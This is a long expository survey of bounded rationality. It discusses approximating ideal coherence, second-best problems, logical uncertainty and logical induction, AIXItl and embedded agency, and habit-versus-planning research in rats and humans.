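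Different measures of incoherence can rank the same people differently. Suppose one person's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.3, and she is otherwise coherent. Another's add up to 1.2 on each of two unrelated matters. If we add up the discrepancies, the second person is more incoherent, by 0.4 to 0.3. But the first person is more incoherent on the straight-line measure, by 0.21 to 0.20. So "closer to the ideal" has no single meaning until someone chooses and justifies a measure.

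The comparison with physics is also imperfect because physicists add friction back to make their models more accurate, whereas many philosophers treat coherence as the final standard and don't expect realistic assumptions to improve on it. There may also be no single ideal to aim for, just as there may be no fastest possible marathon runner. This worry is less serious for coherence, since nobody can be more than fully coherent. But an agent could be fully coherent and still not know it. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy’s Law Apply in Epistemology?*, asks what an ideal agent should believe about her own cognitive perfection. If she has proved a theorem but has reason to think someone has drugged her, coherence requires her to be certain of the theorem, while modesty seems to require some doubt.

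### Copying part of an ideal

In 1986 the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person for the job, but if he accepts, he will put it off and never write the review. Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5 because the editor can ask someone else, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. An ideal agent would accept and write. If the professor imitates only the first step and accepts, he gets the worst result. If he had a probability p of writing the review after accepting, accepting would be worth 10p, so he should accept only if p were above one half.

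Jackson and Pargetter thought he should decline. The opposing view is that he should accept and write the review, because only his own procrastination stops him. Either way, the example is a problem for the advice to behave as much like the ideal agent as possible.

Daoust (2024) points out in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* that the advice to approximate an ideal is ambiguous. It might mean sharing as many of the ideal's features as possible, or getting a result almost as valuable. Suppose your ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100 people, but nobody comes. Baking for 100 would copy a feature of the ideal and waste the cake. It would be more sensible to copy a relationship, one slice for each guest, and bake nothing.

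But even copying the relationships can make things worse. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved this in 1956 in their theory of the second best. Daoust illustrates it with someone whose welfare depends on amounts a, b and c of apples, bananas and cherries, according to the formula

welfare = ab + bc + ca.

The best combination that the first constraint allows has about 0.577 apples, 0.668 bananas and 0.668 cherries, for a welfare of 1.218. Daoust then adds a second constraint that rules out one of the relationships found in this ideal allocation, but still allows equal amounts of bananas and cherries. The best remaining combination has 0.328 apples, 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries, for a welfare of 1.108. Keeping bananas and cherries equal, as in the ideal, would give a welfare of at most about 1.097.

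Problems of this kind arise when the value of one thing depends on how much there is of another. A car is no use for getting to work without petrol, and a second car is useful mainly when the first breaks down. Accepting the invitation is valuable only if the professor then writes the review.

Staffel's account answers the simplest version of the objection because it measures the distance between whole sets of beliefs, rather than counting the features an agent shares with the ideal. The last row of the table above shows why this matters. Suppose the walker's evidence supports her 0.9 confidence in rain, and her only mistake is her 0.3 confidence in no rain. Lowering the 0.9 to 0.7 would make her perfectly coherent but raise her average error from 0.22 to 0.26. Moving to the nearest coherent pair would reduce it to 0.20.

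However, an agent may have to satisfy other norms besides coherence, such as matching its beliefs to the evidence. Daoust reports Staffel's own view that second-best problems can arise if these norms have different sources and conflict, and he thinks her theory seems to meet the conditions of Lipsey and Lancaster's theorem. By her result, a safe path towards coherence exists, but a limited agent still has to find it, which is easy with two probabilities and very hard with thousands of connected ones. Staffel finds that an incoherent thinker can always form new degrees of belief without becoming more incoherent, but that knowing which patterns of reasoning are good is little help to someone who starts from irrational beliefs. Her account is also about beliefs, so it doesn't cover what the professor should do.

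In *Second best epistemology*, Joshua DiPaolo (2019) distinguishes norms of perfection, which describe how a perfect agent would behave, from norms of compensation, which are rules for how imperfect agents should make up for their imperfections. Declining the review would compensate for procrastination. Becoming less confident when an equally able colleague disagrees would compensate for one's own fallibility. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks this distinction is a useful way to reconcile apparently conflicting demands, but adds that it gives no argument against someone who would rather stick to their original assessment and accept the risk of being badly wrong.

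### Whether "ought" implies "can"

Many critics of the ideal argue that it can't be the right standard for people because they can't meet it. We can set out the argument in four steps:

1. An agent ought to do something only if it can.
2. No limited agent can keep all its beliefs coherent.
3. So it is false that a limited agent ought to keep all its beliefs coherent.
4. So coherence is not the standard by which to judge limited agents.

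The first step seems right for physical actions. If a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground and Beth can't lift it, it isn't true that she ought to lift it, though she ought to call for help. The step is less clear for beliefs. The philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued in 1985 that a person may be unable to form the belief that best fits their evidence. For example, a mother might be psychologically unable to believe that her son is guilty of a crime, even though the evidence against him is overwhelming. Many people would still say that she ought to believe it. Feldman and Conee also mention standards for top grades and great art that most people can't reach. These examples are weaker, because somebody can usually reach such standards, and a teacher who set one that nobody could meet would be unreasonable.

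For the second step, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered how long it would take to check a set of beliefs for consistency. With 140 logically independent beliefs, there are 2¹⁴⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁴², combinations of true and false to check. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an extremely fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. People therefore can't check all their beliefs in this way, but they can have consistent beliefs without checking them, for example if all their beliefs happen to be true. The second step should therefore be that no limited agent can make sure it stays coherent, which is more plausible.

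The move from the third step to the fourth is the weakest part of the argument. We can evaluate someone without saying that they have failed in a duty. A small child isn't an excellent runner, because she can't run a mile in under four minutes, but nobody blames her for it. In the same way, a person with incoherent beliefs could be less than fully rational without being at fault. "Ought implies can" restricts what we may demand of people, but it doesn't rule out comparing them against a standard they can't meet.

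This reply defends the ideal as a measure of how good an agent's beliefs are, but not as a source of advice. It also depends on separating the question of what is ideal from the question of what to do. Thorstad is inclined to reject that separation in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* (2023). He notes that we don't recognise a special sense of rational action that ignores how much people can lift, and he doubts that we need a sense of rational thought that ignores how much they can compute. But he leaves open the weaker view that both kinds of evaluation are legitimate.

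### Standards for limited agents

Critics who reject the ideal standard have to provide another one. Cherniak proposed "minimal rationality", which requires an agent to perform some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that its beliefs and desires make appropriate. If its beliefs are inconsistent, it must sometimes remove some of the inconsistencies. Cherniak thought it would be irrational for a person to try to remove them all, because people often have better things to do with their time.

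The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried that these conditions are too weak. Someone who removed a few inconsistencies, but only on Tuesdays, would satisfy them. Cherniak's theory of "feasible inferences" is more demanding. It uses facts about human memory to determine what information is readily available to people, and sets a higher standard when it is. But the standard is based on a typical human's abilities, so it is unclear whether Alice is irrational if she fails to draw a conclusion that is obvious to her but not to most people.

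A more general problem is deciding which limits should lower the standard. The philosopher Jennifer Carr, whose argument Thorstad discusses, observes that most people would make allowances for limited memory and processing speed, but not for delusional reasoning or overestimating one's own driving ability. She doubts there is a principled way to draw the line. If there isn't, what counts as rational for a limited agent depends on which of its failings we choose to excuse.

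Thorstad suggests that the standard should be lowered only for limits of the agent's cognitive architecture, the parts of its mind that stay the same over time and across tasks. A person's working memory capacity is part of her architecture, but the beliefs she is holding in it are not, and neither is the fact that she has forgotten her partner's birthday. An unreliable method of reasoning doesn't lower the standard either, because the same architecture could run a better one. This proposal handles Carr's examples well, and it also helps with Alice, because her own architecture matters rather than a typical human's. People can still dispute where architecture ends, but Thorstad regards this as an ordinary scientific disagreement.

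The proposal applies differently to artificial agents. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) describes how AI researchers use rationality as a benchmark for the systems they design. A developer who finds that a system's architecture prevents it from reasoning well can build a different one, and so may be able to remove a limit that the system itself cannot change.

Thorstad asks which ways of thinking best serve some goal, such as accuracy, given a fixed architecture and environment. The goal can even be expected utility, as it is in bounded optimality, so his approach can share the ideal agent's goal while denying that a limited agent should try to resemble the ideal agent. The philosopher Adam Morton is more sceptical of cut-down versions of the formal theory. In *Human bounds* (2010), he recommends describing the situations limited agents can hope to achieve, and the virtues that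 help them do so, instead of laying down rules.

Thorstad's example of a distant tree shows how the standards can differ. The evidence makes the tree 70% likely to be a pine and 30% likely to be a birch. An ideal agent forced to name the tree would always say "pine" and would be right 70% of the time. In many experiments, people instead match their answers to the probabilities, saying "pine" about 70% of the time and "birch" the rest. This makes them right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time.

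But we would expect matching from someone who recalls a single example and answers accordingly. Recalling three examples and going with the majority would raise her accuracy to about 61%. If the two extra examples take enough time or effort, the improvement of 3 percentage points isn't worth it. So her method may be the best one available to her, even though it departs from the ideal.

### When ignoring information helps

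The case for simple methods so far has been that they save time and effort. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues make a stronger claim, that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one even with unlimited computation. Their approach, known as ecological rationality, is to judge a rule by how well it works in a particular environment. In one of Gigerenzer's examples, a pilot who sees another plane approaching should dive away immediately if it doesn't move relative to a scratch on the windscreen. The rule works without speeds or distances because of the geometry of collisions.

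To see how ignoring information can improve accuracy, we can divide a method's error into two parts. Imagine using the method many times, each time with a fresh sample of data. Its bias is the difference between its average estimate and the truth. Its variance measures how much its estimates jump around from one sample to the next. The average squared error is

error = bias² + variance.

A flexible method can fit many patterns, which tends to reduce its bias. But it also fits chance features of the sample, which is called overfitting, and this increases its variance. When the method predicts something partly random, there is a further error that no method can remove.

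Suppose you want to estimate how good a restaurant is from four reviews. The true scores of restaurants in the city have an average of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. Individual reviews vary around a restaurant's true score with a standard deviation of 3. A simple rule is to ignore the reviews and always guess 7. A richer rule is to average the reviews. The table also includes two Bayesian estimates, which combine the reviews with a prior, the agent's probabilities before seeing the reviews. Both Bayesians know that the average true score is 7, but one wrongly believes that the true scores have a standard deviation of 3.

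| Method, with four reviews | Squared bias (average over restaurants) | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the reviews | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Bayesian with the right prior | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Bayesian with the wrong prior | 0.04 | 1.44 | 1.48 |

The simple rule has less than half the error of the average, and this would be true even with unlimited computation. The advantage depends on the amount of data. With nine reviews the two rules are equally good, and with sixteen the average does better, with an error of 0.56.

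Under the recognition heuristic, Gigerenzer's best-known rule, someone who recognises the name of only one of the two tennis players in a match predicts that this player will win. The rule works only for people who know a little about tennis, since someone who recognises every player or none can't use it. Gigerenzer reported in 2007 that it picked the winner in about 70% of Wimbledon matches. Partial ignorance can therefore produce predictions much better than chance, but whether the rule beats a richer model depends on how well that model predicts the same matches. The rule also doesn't account for new information, such as an injury to the recognised player during the match. A person could override it in such cases, but watching for them takes some of the effort the rule was meant to save.

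A defender of the ideal can reply that an ideal Bayesian with the right prior would not do worse with more information. In the restaurant example, this Bayesian does better than either rule because she gives the four reviews a weight of only about 0.31 and the rest to the city's average. With sixteen reviews, her error falls to 0.36. On this view, the simple rule succeeds because it comes closer than the average does to what an ideal agent would conclude from so few reviews.

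This explains well why the simple rule works, but it relies on the right prior. A Bayesian with the wrong prior is just as coherent, yet does worse than someone who ignores the reviews. Good's theorem about free evidence doesn't rule this out, because it concerns what an agent expects given its own probabilities. She expects the reviews to reduce her error from 9 to 1.8, but they actually increase it from 1 to 1.48. A limited agent that doesn't know how reliable its assumptions are may therefore do better with a crude rule that has worked in similar environments than with a fully coherent calculation.

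### When there is no ideal to approach

All of this assumes that there is a fact about what the ideal agent would do in the limited agent's place. The philosopher Elijah Millgram thinks that for most people there usually isn't. His *Bounded Agency* (2019) contrasts two ways of understanding bounded rationality. On the older one, limited agents use shortcuts because the correct way of working out what to do takes too long. On the newer one, there is often no correct way for the shortcuts to approximate.

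Millgram argues that hardly anyone has a utility function, because hardly anyone's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He writes that in such cases the ideal of maximising expected utility is "not merely infeasible but moot". More computing power wouldn't help, since there is nothing to maximise. He adds that the list of options may be open-ended, in which case comparing all of them isn't a well-defined task either.

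The philosopher John Pollock argued that finding the best plan is infeasible because there are too many possible plans. Someone who makes 300 decisions in a week, with two options each time, has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, to choose from. Pollock also argued that no definition of "best" gives us reason to expect that a best plan exists. He recommended starting with a plan that is good enough and continually looking for small improvements.

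Millgram's argument doesn't apply directly to Staffel's account, which concerns degrees of belief. Every incoherent set of probabilities has coherent ones near it, which an agent could try to approximate. A defender of the ideal could try the same approach with preferences, by asking which coherent preferences are closest to the ones a person has.

Expected utility theory works quite well as a guide when a person's preferences are merely incomplete. If a job-seeker can't decide how much salary she would give up for a better climate, many different utility functions fit the preferences she does have. All of them rank a job that is worse than another in every respect below that other job, so the theory can still rule out some choices.

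The instruction to move to the nearest coherent preferences works much less well when an agent's preferences conflict. Suppose she prefers the mountains to the seaside, the seaside to the city, and the city to the mountains. Reversing any one of these preferences would make them coherent, but her best choice would be the mountains, the seaside or the city depending on which one she reversed. All three changes are equally small, so she can't use the instruction to choose where to go on holiday.

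## Reasoning without knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs

Incoherent degrees of belief always have coherent ones near them, but an agent may be unable to work out which ones they are. Consider someone who wonders whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. She hasn't calculated it, so she gives the claim a probability of 0.1. This seems sensible, but probability theory forbids it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use this example to show the conflict, which takes four steps:

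1. If one statement logically implies another, the first can't be more probable than the second.
2. Suppose the digit is a 7. This is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2".
3. So she must be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.
4. If the digit isn't a 7, the same reasoning applies to the claim that it isn't.

Her probability must therefore be 1 or 0, and she has to pick the right one without doing the calculation. Her doubt is an example of logical uncertainty, which thinking alone could remove, unlike doubt about how a coin landed in the next room.

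The requirement of logical omniscience also makes it hard to explain how scientists learn from their own calculations. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein then showed that general relativity accounts for the difference, and physicists took his result as strong support for general relativity. A logically omniscient physicist would have seen the connection as soon as she considered the theory, so she could never have become more confident by discovering it.

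### Worlds an agent has not ruled out

The argument from sure losses applies to our doubter too. Suppose the digit is a 3. A bookmaker who has calculated it could sell her, for 9 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. Her loss is certain in the sense that it occurs in every logically possible world.

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed looking instead at the worlds the agent hasn't yet ruled out, which he called personally possible. She hasn't ruled out a 7, so from her point of view the ticket might win. But suppose she gave each of the ten digits a probability of 0.2. She would then pay up to $2 for ten tickets, of which exactly one will pay $1. She can see that this loses money, so it is still irrational on Hacking's version.

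In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) defends this change by comparing logical ignorance with other kinds. We don't call a choice irrational just because another would have turned out better, since the agent may not have known that. Nor do we call someone irrational for not knowing that Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, although they are the same man in every possible world. Pettigrew thinks we also shouldn't call a first-year student irrational if she starts out unsure of an unfamiliar logical formula and becomes more confident in it with each row of the truth table she uses to check it.

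It is difficult to say which failures remain irrational. The personally possible worlds depend on how much reasoning someone has done, so a person who never thinks anything through is held to a more lenient standard. If our doubter had never realised that a number has only one digit in each place, even her ten probabilities of 0.2 would meet it. Pettigrew looks for an answer in Good's theorem about free evidence, which suggests criticising people for failing to draw a conclusion when working it out has a positive expected net benefit. But an agent often can't tell how useful a line of reasoning will be before following it, which was also the difficulty with Good's type II rationality. Pettigrew still holds ideal agents, who have no limits on computation or storage, to logical omniscience.

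Hacking's proposal also gives little guidance about which probabilities to have. It allows our doubter to be 99% sure the digit is a 9, as long as her ten probabilities add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard that would count against such baseless confidence, even before anyone had calculated the digit.

### Beliefs as prices

"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises the probabilities every day. A separate process supplies proofs. On day n, for example, it might list every theorem that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner aims to assign good probabilities well before the proofs arrive.

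Garrabrant and colleagues treat each probability as a price. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 0.1 must buy and sell shares in it at 10 cents. A trader is a betting strategy that chooses which shares to buy and sell each day based on the prices so far. The strategy must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time needed to work out day n's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

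A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. We measure both by valuing its shares in every world that the proofs so far have not ruled out. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a proof arrives on day 20. A trader that buys one share a day has risked less than $10 by then. Afterwards it gains 50 cents a day forever, with no further risk. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the market, and a reasoner whose prices satisfy it is a logical inductor.

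Traders can profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose nobody can prove either of two sentences, but someone proves that at least one of them is true. A trader that had bought ten shares in one at 20 cents and ten in the other at 30 cents would have paid $5 for shares now worth at least $10.

The criterion also supports the sensible answer about the digits of pi. Suppose one digit in ten is a 7, but the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" stays near 15 cents as n increases. A trader could sell a share in each of these sentences for 15 cents and pay out 10 cents on average. The price therefore has to approach 10 cents, provided the digits look random to every method with the same running time as the inductor.

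A logical inductor can also learn to assign high probabilities to statements that are easy to write down but hard to prove. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and let the nth statement be that it does so for input n. Once n is large enough, a logical inductor gives the nth statement a high probability by day n, even if checking it would take far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven claims after verifying enough of them.

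"Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. On day n, the algorithm combines the first n traders on a list of all efficient traders, limiting how much each can lose and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders have to respond gradually to changes in price. Consider the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents". If traders could change their behaviour abruptly, they would buy at 49 cents, when the sentence is true, and sell at 50, when it is false, so no price would balance their trades. If they have to shift gradually from buying to selling, they do neither at some price in between.

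### The limit and any particular day

The price of each sentence eventually settles on one value. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and gain 20 cents each time. The limiting prices are also coherent. The prices of theorems approach $1 and those of contradictions approach $0, while the prices of sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute approach values strictly between the two.

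The criterion guarantees much less about any particular day. It excludes only unlimited gains, so it permits any finite number of mistakes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if we change its prices on finitely many days. A logical inductor could therefore give "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 0.01 for the first billion days. Hacking's difficulty applies here too, because the criterion can't show that a particular failure is irrational today.

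We also can't calculate in general how long to wait for the inductor to become confident in a theorem. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any level of confidence short of certainty, and calculate a day after which the inductor's probability would stay above that level if the sentence were a theorem. We could then determine whether any sentence is a theorem, because either we would find a proof or the probability would be too low after one of these deadlines, which would show that the sentence is not a theorem. No program can determine this for every sentence of arithmetic, so no program can calculate the deadlines.

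Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" but give no figure for it, which depends on how the algorithm lists the traders and the possible prices. The traders must be efficient, but the reasoner need not be, and it uses more computing power each day to set prices that no trader can exploit. The algorithm also can't choose which questions to work on, so someone who needs to know about one digit of pi today can't direct it to that digit.

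Even with endless time, no computable method can have every feature we might want from an ideal reasoner. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It seems reasonable to want a reasoner to approach certainty that the conjecture is true as it checks more and more even numbers without finding an exception. But Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method can do this for all such generalisations and also approach coherence. A logical inductor approaches coherence, so if the conjecture were true but unprovable from the inductor's axioms, the inductor would never approach certainty that it is true.

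### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl, the version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, relies on proofs where logical induction relies on prices. It works in four steps:

1. It searches all proofs up to a fixed length for ones showing that a program never overestimates the reward it will earn.
2. It discards any of these programs that are longer than l bits.
3. Before each action, it runs every remaining program for at most t steps. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of its future reward.
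4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

Without the proofs, a bad program could win the comparison by giving an absurdly high estimate. But requiring proofs also excludes good programs. AIXItl ignores a program with an excellent record if no short proof shows that its estimates are never too high, whatever other evidence supports them. The claim that AIXItl outperforms every other agent within the same limits therefore covers only agents that have such a proof.

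AIXItl's running time doubles with each additional bit of program length, so a machine that could run it would be vastly more powerful than the agents AIXItl is guaranteed to match. Matching those agents therefore doesn't make AIXItl bounded-optimal for that machine.

### An agent inside its own world

A faster computer would make both constructions easier to run, but it wouldn't remove a difficulty that Demski and Garrabrant describe in *Embedded Agency* (2019). Someone playing a video game is outside the game and could in principle hold a complete model of it in her head. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about, so a complete model of that world would have to include the agent and the model itself. Suppose the agent's memory holds N bits and the rest of the world contains N + 1. The memory can't record all of those bits unless they follow a pattern that allows a shorter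 description. Adding memory doesn't help, because it adds the same amount of detail to the world.

The real world may well have such a pattern. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent might know the true laws of physics and the world's starting conditions, and that a description of both could be quite short. But the agent could only roughly work out their consequences, so it would still face logical uncertainty.

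An agent that can't represent the truth loses many of the guarantees of Bayesian learning. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses: that it lands heads two-thirds of the time, or one-third. If the agent starts with even odds, each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them. A lead of ten heads makes the agent more than 99.9% sure of the first, and a lead of ten tails makes it equally sure of the second. With a fair coin, both leads will occur again and again, so the agent will keep switching from near-certainty in one hypothesis to near-certainty in the other. Adding the fair coin to the list would solve the problem here, but an embedded agent can't list a complete description of its world among its hypotheses.

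AIXI faces a similar problem when it meets another agent like itself. Its environment then includes an agent that no program can compute, so the true environment is not among those it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that analyses that assume otherwise no longer apply. Computable agents have trouble too. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each try to predict the other by simulating them, neither simulation ever finishes. Reflective oracles solve the problem mathematically by giving random answers where a definite prediction would contradict itself, but they assume agents with unlimited processing power.

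More computation can make an embedded agent choose worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would bring it more money. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. A proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing" would be enough. If such a proof existed, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any statement for which this can be proved is itself provable. So the agent takes the $10 if its search is short, but finds the misleading proof and takes the $5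 if its search is long enough.

This agent is artificial, and a better design might avoid the mistake, but nobody has a fully satisfactory account of how such an agent should reason about actions it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that embedded agents must solve problems "different in kind" from approximate Bayesian updating. Their argument distinguishes embedded agents from the standard ideal agent, which is not part of the world it reasons about. It leaves open the possibility of an ideal for embedded agents, and reflective oracles are a step towards one.

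### Whether more resources would make beliefs ideal

With more time, an agent can work out more of the consequences of its beliefs. Sunehag defines knowing how to solve a task as being able to solve it within a given budget of work. A laptop can calculate the 87,653rd digit of pi almost at once, so by this definition it knows how to find the digit on a budget that would be too small for a person with pen and paper. But no finite budget is enough to work out every consequence of an agent's beliefs.

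A reasoner can approach the right answers in the limit without resembling the ideal agent at any point on the way. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a method that gives every sentence a probability of 0 until someone proves it and 1 afterwards. It ends up right about every theorem but is useless for any open question. A reasoner could also converge on the right answers despite being certain that a program will output 0, and equally certain that it will output 1, until the program finishes.

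Accepting approximate answers does not always let a limited agent come gradually closer to the ideal. Liu, whose result about interpreting signals ruled out efficient exact choice, shows this with the umbrella problem. Always taking the umbrella, whatever the signal, guarantees at least half the best achievable expected utility, because it is worth 5 in any weather and no act is worth more than 10. Under a similar complexity assumption, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, even 51%, for every process and every signal. This is also a worst-case result.

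Logical inductors are attractive because they learn to assign high probabilities to well-supported conjectures before anyone proves them. An ideal agent doesn't need this ability. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it isn't clear that ideal thinkers make inferences at all, since all their information is immediately available to them. A limited agent needs a standard for judging claims it hasn't yet worked out. Coherence alone doesn't provide one, because the only coherent probabilities for a claim about a digit of pi are 0 and 1.

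## Habits and choices computed afresh

Someone who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi can write it down instead of calculating it again. People and animals similarly save effort by repeating a familiar action without working out its consequences. Unlike a digit of pi, however, the value of an action can change. To tell habits from goal-directed actions, psychologists make a reward worthless and see whether the behaviour that earned it persists, as a habit would.

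### The devaluation test

A hungry rat soon learns to press a lever for food pellets. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought the rat presses because it expects food. Edward Thorndike thought that rewards strengthen a direct link between a situation and a response, so that the sight of the lever is enough to trigger a press. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) explains that a rat that no longer wants the food should press less if Tolman is right, but carry on pressing if Thorndike is right.

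Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a test with three stages:

1. The rat learns to press the lever for pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers let it eat pellets until it has had enough, or make it feel sick after eating them.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the researchers count its presses.

The rat gets no pellets in the last stage, so it cannot learn while pressing that they are no longer worth having. It can press less only if it already knows that pressing produces pellets and judges the pellets by its present needs. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that rats with moderate training do press less for devalued pellets than for pellets they still want. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the devalued pellets, which researchers call a habit.

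An overtrained rat can change its behaviour once pressing a lever brings it food again. *Stimulus control of habits* describes an experiment in which some rats felt sick after eating sucrose pellets and then ate far fewer of them. These rats still pressed as often as the others while the levers delivered nothing, but pressed less than the others once the levers delivered pellets again.

### Trying to create habits in people

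Researchers have found it much harder to produce habits in people through longer training. In a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues, 31 people pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate as much of one snack as they wanted. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those who had trained for one day. De Wit and colleagues later reported five experiments, including two attempts to repeat this result.

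| Task | People | Training compared | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding shocks with foot pedals | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | removing one earpiece |
| Earning coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | announcing that some coins now cost points |
| Earning snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | eating one snack until full |
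| Earning snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | eating one snack until full |

In every experiment, people responded less when the outcome had lost its value, and longer training did not reliably change this. In the shock experiment, for example, responses fell by 74% for the disconnected wrist and by 2% for the other. In the noise experiment, the group with 48 trials differed from the group with 4, but the group with 96 did not. We would not expect this pattern if habit grew steadily with training. The two snack experiments are the most informative because both had more participants than the original. Their data favoured, by almost four to one, the hypothesis that training length made no difference.

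These failures don't show that people lack habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, so three days may be too few to form one. Tricomi's participants were also lying in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder for them to think about what they were doing. Some habits outside the laboratory seem to resist devaluation. In a field experiment, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but the habit did not predict how much stale popcorn they ate in a meeting room.

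Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023) had more success with a smartphone game in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*. Participants could open the game at any time to look for gold worth real money. On the third day for one group and the tenth for two others, a message announced that their warehouse was full, so any more gold they found that day would be worthless. In the researchers' regression, visits fell by about 88% after short training and by 72% to 77% after long training. However, a separate score for how flexibly each person behaved did not differ on average between short and long training.

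The devaluation test also can't show whether a person who keeps pressing has a strong habit or is bad at controlling an ordinary one. De Wit and colleagues think the second explanation fits people with obsessive-compulsive disorder better. Another standard test reverses the link between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* that this test is no better than the devaluation test at revealing the effect of long training.

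### Stored values and planning

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed an influential theory of why training makes rats less flexible. Drawing on reinforcement learning, the computational study of how agents learn from rewards, they suggested that the brain has two ways of estimating the value of an action. Model-based control predicts the consequences of each action step by step, like a chess program searching through sequences of moves. Model-free control looks up a value stored from past experience.

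Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat. A model-based rat predicts that pressing the lever will put a pellet in the food tray and that it can then go to the tray and eat, so it gives pressing a value of 1. Once pellets make it sick, it makes the same prediction but gives pressing a value of 0. A model-free rat has stored only the number 1 for pressing, with no record of which food the number came from, so it keeps pressing.

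Stored values change only through experience, and a change in the value of the food takes time to affect the values of earlier actions. Suppose each update moves a stored value halfway towards the value of whatever comes next. After the first bad pellet, the value of going to the tray falls from 1 to 0.5, but the value of pressing the lever is still 1. After the second, going to the tray has a value of 0.25 and pressing the lever has a value of 0.75. Planning avoids this delay, but as Kool et al. (2018) point out, it always takes more time and computation than looking up a stored value.

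Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain relies on whichever method gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Planning makes better use of limited experience, because observing a single outcome can change the estimated value of every action that leads to it. But each step of planning introduces errors, which stored values avoid. With enough training, stored values therefore become more reliable than planning for actions several steps away from the reward.

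This explains why extensively trained rats remain flexible in some tasks. Rats that learn to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another stay sensitive to devaluation, according to the theory, because they have less experience of each action. Rats also seem to stay flexible about going to the food tray, which is only one step from eating, though the evidence is weaker. The theory's predictions depend on how much error each step of planning adds. Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the general pattern of results, not exact response rates.

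Brain damage provides separate evidence for two systems. Rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, stay sensitive to devaluation however long they train. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex are insensitive even after moderate training. The first kind of damage removes the habit and the second removes the planning, which would be hard to explain if habits were just a less careful kind of planning. In rats, at least, habitual and goal-directed control therefore seem to differ in structure as well as in how much computation they use.

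### Habits that store no values

A rival theory is that habits don't contain values. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, proposed a model in which performing an action directly strengthens the tendency to perform it again in the same situation. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* traces this idea to Thorndike's law of exercise, which says that people tend to repeat what they have done before, whether or not it was rewarding. Thorndike is better known for his law of effect, which says that animals tend to repeat rewarded actions.

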